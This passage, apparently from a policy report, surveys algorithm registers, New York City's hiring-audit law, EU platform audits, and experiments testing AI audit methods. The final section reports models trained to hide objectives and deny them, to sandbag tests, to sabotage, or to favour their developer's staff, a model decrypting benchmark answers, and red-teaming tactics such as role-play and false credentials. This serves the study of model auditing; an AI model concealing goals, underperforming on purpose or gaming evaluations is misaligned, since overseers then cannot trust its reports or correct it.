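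City staff then showed the researchers the rights assessment itself. The assessment showed that nobody was tracking the tool's errors, so the city could not know how often the tool was wrong. An auditor would have reported this as a serious failing, but the register entry was complete without mentioning it. The study had only eight participants and covered one tool, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

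For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and campaign groups, and analysed 33 policy documents. The study found that public bodies disclosed information selectively and that outside watchdogs did not find the register useful. But it also suggests that filling in the form can make organisations more careful. The Dutch competition and consumer authority, which has 15 entries, told Digital Government that registration forced it to decide what it counted as an algorithm and gave it a clearer picture of its own systems.

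This benefits the organisation more than the public. A large AI developer would probably gain less, because it already knows which models it has trained, whereas a city may have bought dozens of tools through different departments.

### The UK's transparency records

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing public-sector algorithms, in November 2021. Each record explains how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions about citizens. Departments were slow to use the template. According to *How is AI being used in UK government?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, only two more records had appeared in 2024 when the *Guardian* asked about the shortage that November. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent".

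The government had announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. The mandate took time to have an effect. Some time after it, the Open Government Partnership counted only 59 systems and noted that departments needed time and support to identify the tools they were using. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that there were 125 records by April 2026.

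The same article reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. How complete those records are depends on how thoroughly the departments searched, and this claim does not cover the many public bodies attached to them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that might harm law enforcement, safety or commercial interests, or help people to cheat a system.

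The records cover a mixture of tools. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts and a tool that rates garages by how likely they are to be breaking the rules on vehicle tests, which garage owners could reasonably want to know about.

There is less evidence that the public reads the records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government evaluated the records' effect on public understanding and trust by analysing the published records. This kind of analysis can show whether a record is clear, but evaluators would have to ask readers whether it changed their minds.

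### Canada's impact assessments

Since April 2019, Canadian government departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers determine the system's impact level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must publish the final results and update them when the system's functions or scope change.

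The department answers the questions itself, but Canada also has a peer review process. Outside experts in the relevant field check the assessment and its supporting documents for accuracy, technical soundness and ethical problems, according to a Government of Canada guide. This is closer to an audit than anything in the Dutch or British systems, though it relies on documents that the department supplies.

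Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that had written the rules. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven, as it told parliament in *CIMM* (2023).

These assessments provide one of the clearest examples of outside use. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how automated systems affect clients. The decisions at stake include whether a refugee may work and whether a couple must live apart. Unlike most visitors to a register, the lawyer has a case to argue and knows what to look for.

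In November 2025 Canada added a broader AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its systems. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register, and 86% of the systems are for internal use. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Many describe gains in speed or accuracy but do not mention errors or how much freedom staff have to disagree with the software. The register covers far more systems than the impact assessments do, but a lawyer would learn much less from each entry.

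### The two parts of China's registry

China's algorithm registry, like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose, covers private companies and keeps much of what they report confidential. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the first 30 public filings with the manual companies follow when filing.

The public part of the filings was almost useless, and a typical filing was one page long. Weibo, a social network, gave an easily guessed description of how it ranks popular searches. It adds together measures of searching, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction.

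The manual showed that the authorities receive much more. Companies have to name each dataset they used to train the algorithm, give its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload an assessment of the algorithm's security. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials get the code. They also doubted that the regulator had enough technical staff, citing a report that employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

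Sheehan and Du nevertheless thought the registry could be built on, because once officials had a rough picture of the important algorithms, they would know what to ask for next. China added a more demanding filing process for generative AI in 2023, although this does not prove that the registry made it possible.

Scholars disagree about how demanding that process is. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Zhang says lawyers have observed that many companies now merely register with local offices, while Sheehan believes that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. Readers can't resolve this disagreement from the public list because it shows only completed filings.

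Researchers have also used the list to study China's AI industry. *China's AI Landscape* analyses registry data to argue that private companies, not the state, drive the development of Chinese AI, and that local governments compete to attract them. Even entries with little detail can support this kind of research, which requires only the names of the companies that have filed, their locations and what they offer.

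### Coverage, accuracy and acceptability

Researchers need a second list to judge whether a register is complete. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*, Das and Guha (2026) compared four national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate collection of government AI projects across Europe.

| Country | Entries in the national register | Entries in the separate collection | Confirmed in both |
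|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |

The Dutch register contained only about 5% of the systems in the separate collection, while Norway's contained 74%. The 5% figure may understate the Dutch register's coverage of government algorithms, because the separate collection includes many pilot projects and the same tool may appear under different names. Neither list can be assumed to be complete.

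Accuracy is harder to study because someone has to compare the entries with the facts. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agencies' AI inventories it reviewed, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026). Asking for more information does not necessarily make entries more complete. Das and Guha found that the American inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics they looked for, more than any other, but agencies had filled in only 55% of the information on average. Argentina's inventory asked about five topics and had answers to all of them.

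Studies of a register's coverage and accuracy cannot show whether a registered system is acceptable. Canada's register, for example, includes a search tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data. Even if a researcher confirmed every word of the entry, it would still be unclear whether the tool flags too many innocent people, whether it flags some nationalities more often without good reason, or whether the agency needs all that data. The first two questions require tests on real cases, and all three require a standard to judge against.

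Readers can rarely learn from the registers who has independently evaluated a system. Das and Guha compared the fields in 16 registers and collections. Only the French and American ones have a field for outside evaluation, and only the American one has a field for how a person can appeal.

### Harmless systems and unearned legitimacy

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for helping people to see AI as an ordinary public service. Cath and Jansen replied that this effect worried them, because a list of chatbots and parking cameras makes government AI look harmless while the systems most likely to hurt people, in welfare and policing, stay off it. They called the result "ethics theater". Earlier that year, the Dutch government had resigned after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Cath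 and Jansen doubted that a voluntary register would have listed a system like that.

Critics were right that registers disclose selectively, as Nieuwenhuizen's interviews later confirmed. Britain's exemptions and the restricted section of the EU database also keep many policing systems out of public view. But the claim that registers list only harmless systems is out of date. The welfare tool that de Troya and colleagues studied is on its city's register, labelled "high risk", and Canada lists software that scores parcels for border checks. Even in 2020, Amsterdam's algorithm for finding illegal holiday lets mattered to the people it picked out.

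The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because a resident who reads that a city has carried out a rights assessment will probably assume that the tool passed. People could make the same assumption about large models if developers advertised registration as a sign of quality, as a company might with a safety certificate.

Defenders reply that an incomplete register still gives auditors and journalists somewhere to start. Some evidence supports this. De Troya and colleagues used the welfare tool's entry to draw a first map of the system, and campaigners and ombudsman staff then used it to work out what was missing. They learned from the entry which assessments existed, so they knew what to ask for. Missing records can be informative too. Because Britain had promised to publish records, the *Guardian* could hold a minister to account for their absence.

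This defence works best when the register's readers can demand more information. The researchers learned about the missing error figures only because the city cooperated, and a developer of large models may refuse to. The defence also depends on the register being public. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, only officials would receive the details, so a journalist would have little to start from. New York's list will be public but will give only developers' names.

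A register of large models could keep trade secrets confidential and still publish each model's name and release date, whether it has had an independent audit, what the audit covered and where to read the report. If there was no audit, the register should record that. Peljto and colleagues cite a recommendation that public bodies explain missing information instead of leaving a field blank, and developers could do the same. Officials could also check a few entries each year against training logs and contracts. With only a few dozen large developers to cover, this would be far easier than checking every algorithm used by Dutch municipalities.

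## How mandatory algorithm audits have worked

Audit laws require an outside check, whereas registers rely on what organisations report about themselves. Two such laws have operated long enough for researchers to study them. New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in 2024. Neither law covers the release of large models, but both show how companies and auditors behave when audits are compulsory. In New York, much of the trouble came from letting employers decide whether the law applied to them.

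### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs based in the city. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same software.

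The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) counts screening applicants as a decision, but not searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied. The employer is responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built the tool, and the audit must be less than a year old. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve or license auditors.

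The employer has to publish a summary on its website with:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data
- the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two
- the number of people whose group is unknown

The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but the employer does not have to offer everyone a human reviewer. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

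A bad audit result has no consequences under this law. The employer can publish it and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies and the published figures might help someone sue.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in these audits compares each group with the group that does best:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group**

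For example, a tool might advance 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

The ratio does not show how large the gap in selection rates is or whether it could be due to chance. Selection rates of 3% and 2% also give 0.67, as do rates of 90% and 60%, though the gap is 1 percentage point in the first case and 30 in the second. Selecting three out of ten applicants from one group and two out of ten from another gives the same ratio, but that difference could easily be chance. If the auditor compared rejections instead, the rates in the example would be 70% and 80%, and the ratio would be a more reassuring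 0.88.

The ratio also does not identify the cause of a disparity. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, objects that the required statistics do not control for differences between applicants, such as education. A low ratio might reflect a biased tool or a difference in qualifications, and a high one might occur despite bias against a group whose applicants were better qualified. The test on Alderbrook's model avoided this problem by using identical CVs, but it could not show what happened to real applicants.

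Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio between the groups is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 10%, and these are 120 men and 80 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.67, which the published audit would not show.

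### How many employers published an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from an applicant's point of view a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

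The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The documents were hard to find, and no report explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

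The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding no audit report, and only some of them would break the city's rules.

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
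| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is keeping it back | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the law requires a conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but outsiders could not check.

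The fifth reason deserves the most suspicion. The maximum daily fine for one violation adds up to $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so an employer with a poor audit may find it cheaper to break the law than to publish. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In the reports that remained public, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. So few low ratios could mean that the software treats groups similarly, but they could also mean that employers with bad results kept them private.

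### What the published audits contained

More audits had been published by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit.

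In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, which counted individual ratios, because one audit may contain dozens of them. The low ratios all appeared in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. This is a good argument for requiring the combined categories. But an audit may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of its data, and this often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

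The data behind the ratios were often poor. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from many companies, so a reader usually can't tell how much of the data is the employer's own. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same result, so this method would make any tool look unbiased.

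Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, often because applicants didn't have to state it, and in some audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *s* of a group's *n* known members were selected, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

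In the earlier example, the tool selected 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the impact ratio was 0.67. If there were also 500 applicants of unknown race, all of them in fact Black, the true ratio would depend on how many of them the tool selected. If it rejected them all, the selection rate would be 200 in 1,500, or 13%, and the ratio would fall to 0.44. If it selected them all, the rate would be 47% and the ratio 1.56. An auditor who reports only 0.67 therefore makes the ratio look far more certain than the data allow.

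In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is a fairer estimate but still large.

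Yearly renewal was also inconsistent. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 could be matched with one from 2024. Some employers had overwritten the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address, and at least one new report seemed to use data from the same period as the old one.

### The auditors' experience

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out wrong but has to be made before the others.

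Getting the data was the main practical difficulty. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some vendors refused to release them or pointed to non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. The city forbids guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that people still inferred both from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the population.

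An auditor could also have cheated easily. The rules barely specify which records to include, and one interviewee pointed out that anyone acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave "stellar results". The interviewees denied doing this, and the study did not check their work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* similarly criticizes the city's rules for allowing an employer to leave out certain periods as long as it discloses the choice. It notes that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

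The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some prepared companies for an audit, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified other people's audits. A few did several of these jobs for the same client. Two interviewees contrasted practice under the New York law with financial auditing in the United States, where auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Others thought they could do a better audit after helping the client tidy up its data. That is probably true, but an auditor who has advised on the data is partly checking their own advice.

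The interviews also provide the best evidence that the law did some good. Several auditors reported that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss them more widely. Wright and colleagues heard from one employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Nobody can yet tell whether hiring has become fairer.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies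 and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies the city checked came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The city therefore didn't check employers that had published nothing, only those that had at least tried to comply.

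The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and make more use of the city's own technical experts. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect the same.

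The refusal to look beyond complaints is the most serious of the three. Applicants who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about, so the system is least likely to catch the most complete breaches.

Other places have been slow to copy the audit requirement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York City's but requires only notices, though courts may take an employer's bias testing into account. In Illinois, an amendment to the state's human rights law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Unlike New York City's law, the amendment gives employers a reason to care about the result of a test.

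### Audits of very large platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they have met their duties under the Act, which include assessing the "systemic risks" of their services, reducing them, and offering a version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from accountancy for high but not absolute confidence.

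The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a gap in its paperwork can get the same overall opinion as one that fails to protect children. The conclusions on each duty are therefore much more useful. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes and the platform must take the necessary measures, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains in an account of the rules for advertisers. The platform may reject a recommendation, but unlike an employer in New York, it must then justify this and describe what it will do instead.

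Large accounting firms have done much of the work. EY audited Facebook and Instagram in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also cites first-round reports on Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube and four other Google services. Anyone can read these reports, though companies may remove confidential material. This is much better for readers than New York's system, because the Act names the companies it covers, so a missing report would be obvious.

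The weakness of these audits is their benchmarks. An auditor can easily check whether a platform offers a feed without profiling, but it is much harder to check whether the platform has assessed systemic risks "diligently" or reduced them enough, because the Act gives no figure for either. The auditor then has to choose a benchmark or accept the platform's own, so two audit firms could reach different opinions on the same facts. One way to make the judgement firmer, examined in *Doing Audits Right*, is to draw a sample of content and analyse it against the law. With a proper sample, an auditor could estimate how much illegal material a platform fails to remove, instead of confirming that it has a removal procedure.

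*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, also argues for testing the algorithms themselves. To test the feed without profiling, an auditor might open two new accounts, use them to watch very different videos, turn profiling off on both, and check whether their feeds still differ. This would catch a setting that does nothing, which a review of documents could miss.

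The other common complaint is that the platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives a firm that wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. Under the Act, the fee cannot depend on the result, the firm cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it must step aside after ten years in a row. These safeguards remove the most blatant conflicts of interest but leave the main one, because the platform can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Britain's Online Safety Act offers a partial alternative by letting the regulator, Ofcom, call for a report from a "skilled person" when it wants to investigate a possible failure.

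### Audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing" when a company presents a narrow or weak audit as proof that its system is sound in general. The audit itself may be accurate, and the harm comes from the company, the auditor or the press overstating its findings.

In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor whose audit supposedly ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and presented its results on a dashboard where every light was green. One auditor gave tools a "pass" without knowing the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. New York's law does not require companies to prove that their software is free from bias, although news reports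 said otherwise when it took effect. Its audits do not cover age or disability.

These examples show that companies make the claims, but not how many applicants or customers believe them.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. The most relevant to audit-washing are published rules for turning results into a verdict, an estimate of how far missing data could change the figures, and measurements at the cut-off scores employers actually use. They also want employers to submit every audit to a public archive, so that nobody can quietly replace a bad one, and to register a compliant audit before they start using a tool. This last proposal would combine registration and auditing in one step. It would also deal with much of the null compliance problem, because an official could ask any employer using a tool for its registration number. The employer would still have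 to admit that its tool was covered.

Groves and colleagues propose duties for vendors, standards for auditors and a legal right to the data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires a stated outcome, which would also help, but only if the criteria appear next to it. Without them, the requirement could worsen the problem of results reported only as "passed".

A minimum acceptable ratio is more controversial. Wright and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary minimum would improve the law. It would stop employers from publishing a poor result and continuing to use the tool, but it would also give them a stronger reason to hide a poor result or choose data that improve it. A minimum therefore makes sense only with an archive and an authority that checks. *Outsider Oversight* similarly concluded in 2022, before New York's law took effect, that audits are unlikely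 to make anyone accountable without institutions to support them.

### What carries over to large models

The most useful lesson for large models is to decide who needs an audit by facts that an official can check. Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act already do this, because they rely on computation and money rather than on how much weight a manager gives to a score. An ethics audit law could easily lose this advantage, for example by applying only to models that "significantly affect people's rights". Developers would then decide for themselves that their models did not, and a missing audit would again not prove that a developer had broken the law.

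The duty should also fall on whoever holds the evidence. New York's employers had to persuade vendors to share data, whereas the developer of a large model has the weights, the training records and the logs. Audits of applications, the third layer in the plan by Mökander and colleagues, would raise the same difficulty as in New York. The company in Lyon that built a hiring tool on Alderbrook's model would, much like a New York employer, depend on another company for evidence, so its auditor would need a legal right to ask Alderbrook for information.

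Someone must check the auditors too. The Comptroller's staff could check the audits from public websites because they were mostly simple tables. An audit of a large model draws on contracts, interviews and confidential tests, so checking it would take the kind of repeat audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Repeat audits are expensive, but there are few large developers, and repeating one or two audits a year would probably be enough to make the other auditors more careful.

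The impact ratio does not transfer to large AI models. It compares how often a decision selects people from different groups, and a model that drafts letters or explains homework has no selection rate. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing each person's group. New York's employers often lacked this information about people who had filled in an application form, and a chatbot's developer will usually know far less about its users. Paired prompts work better here because the auditor decides which name or dialect goes into each one, but they cover only the uses the auditor thinks of.

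Audits before release also differ from these audits in timing. Three-quarters of the reports in New York used records of real applicants, and the European audits review a year of a platform's operation. An unused model has no such records, so an audit before release must depend mostly on test data, which was the least reliable part of New York's system. Any law that requires such an audit should specify how auditors build their tests, make them publish the method, and require a second audit once there are real records to compare with the first audit's results.

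The European audits are the closer precedent in breadth, since a platform, like a large AI model, can harm many kinds of people in many ways. But a platform provides a known service. Its auditor can check whether a feed protects children because it is clear what the feed is for and that children use it. The auditor of a general-purpose model would first have to decide which uses to examine and what counts as good enough in each, and a developer that pays for the audit will have views on both.

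## Experiments that test audit methods

Audits before release depend heavily on tests, so the tests need checking too. Researchers check them by deliberately training a fault into a model and seeing whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it. In these experiments, auditors have found many of the faults, missed others, and sometimes reported faults in models that had none. Most of the experiments concern deception or sabotage, but an ethics auditor would use much the same methods to look for bias or manipulation.

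### Five ways to test a model

The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The auditor asks the model every question under the same settings and reports the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their answers tend to leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines a test that asks models to find obscure information on the web, where they can come across the answers in academic papers and blog posts. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

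Paired prompts, as in the hiring test on Alderbrook's model, isolate the effect of one detail, but the auditor learns nothing about the effects of details that stay the same.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the auditor picks a behaviour that should never occur, such as revealing a stranger's address, and writes a prompt to provoke it. If the model refuses, the auditor tries again with a role-play, a false credential or a longer conversation. A single success proves that the model can fail in this way, but not that it often does. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic advises caution about failure rates from such searches, because the searchers were looking for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

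In automated auditing, the auditor gives instructions and tools to another model, called the "investigator". The investigator questions the target model, guesses what is wrong, tests the guess and reports back. A person should still read the transcripts, since the investigator can be wrong.

The fifth method is to inspect the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. The auditor records them while the model handles chosen prompts, then looks for patterns. A probe is a small program that learns from examples to recognise one pattern, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features that people can label. The auditor can also change the activations to "steer" the model, for instance towards honesty, and see whether its answers change.

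### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of human auditors. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers trained their language model to do whatever it believed reward models score too highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this.

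Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the data, tried to trick the model with prompts, and inspected its activations. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not identify the objective.

This result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it is one failure by one team, and the teams also differed in skill. The training data was also an unusually good source of clues, because the researchers had taught the model its objective partly through documents that described it. A real developer's data would rarely describe a fault so plainly.

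Human experiments of this kind are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot take part again. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the same task to an investigator model with tools for chat, data analysis and inspecting activations. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

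### Which tools help an investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models to compare auditing tools. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, several of which would concern an ethics auditor, such as trying to make users emotionally attached to the model or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to teach the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess them.

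The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end of each trial it listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted the trial as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
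| Forcing the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools achieved these rates only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often didn't use the tools it had, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used that tool.

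One of the faulty models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts on one version and 15 of 16 on another.

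Some tools made the results worse. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Tools that inspect activations raised the average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

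The success rates overstate the audits' value in one respect, because an auditor who sends a developer ten suspicions, only one of them correct, has not established much. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they trained each fault into the model deliberately and narrowly, which may make it easier to find than a fault that arises by accident. Their main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

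*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that biases are easier to find when a model mentions them in the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. The experiment tested an investigator on medical models with planted biases. Using only prompts and replies, the investigator did better the more often a model mentioned its bias in this reasoning, a strong correlation of 0.79. An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning is therefore most likely to miss the biases that it never mentions.

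### False accusations

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so an auditor who suspected every model would have raised no false alarms. A real auditor must also recognize when a model is sound. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model is "sandbagging" when it hides what it can do, which might lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards.

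One team trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests and three to perform normally. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. The harmless habits had made the normal models look suspicious.

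The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly. Training was nevertheless the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved a normal model too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities.

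Anthropic had better results when it tested the audit it uses on its own models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this was a much easier task. Neither experiment involved enough models to estimate how often auditors make mistakes, but they show that an auditor should try each method on models known to be sound before using it to accuse anyone.

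### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than prompts and answers. They give several reasons:

- A finite number of queries cannot prove that a failure never happens.
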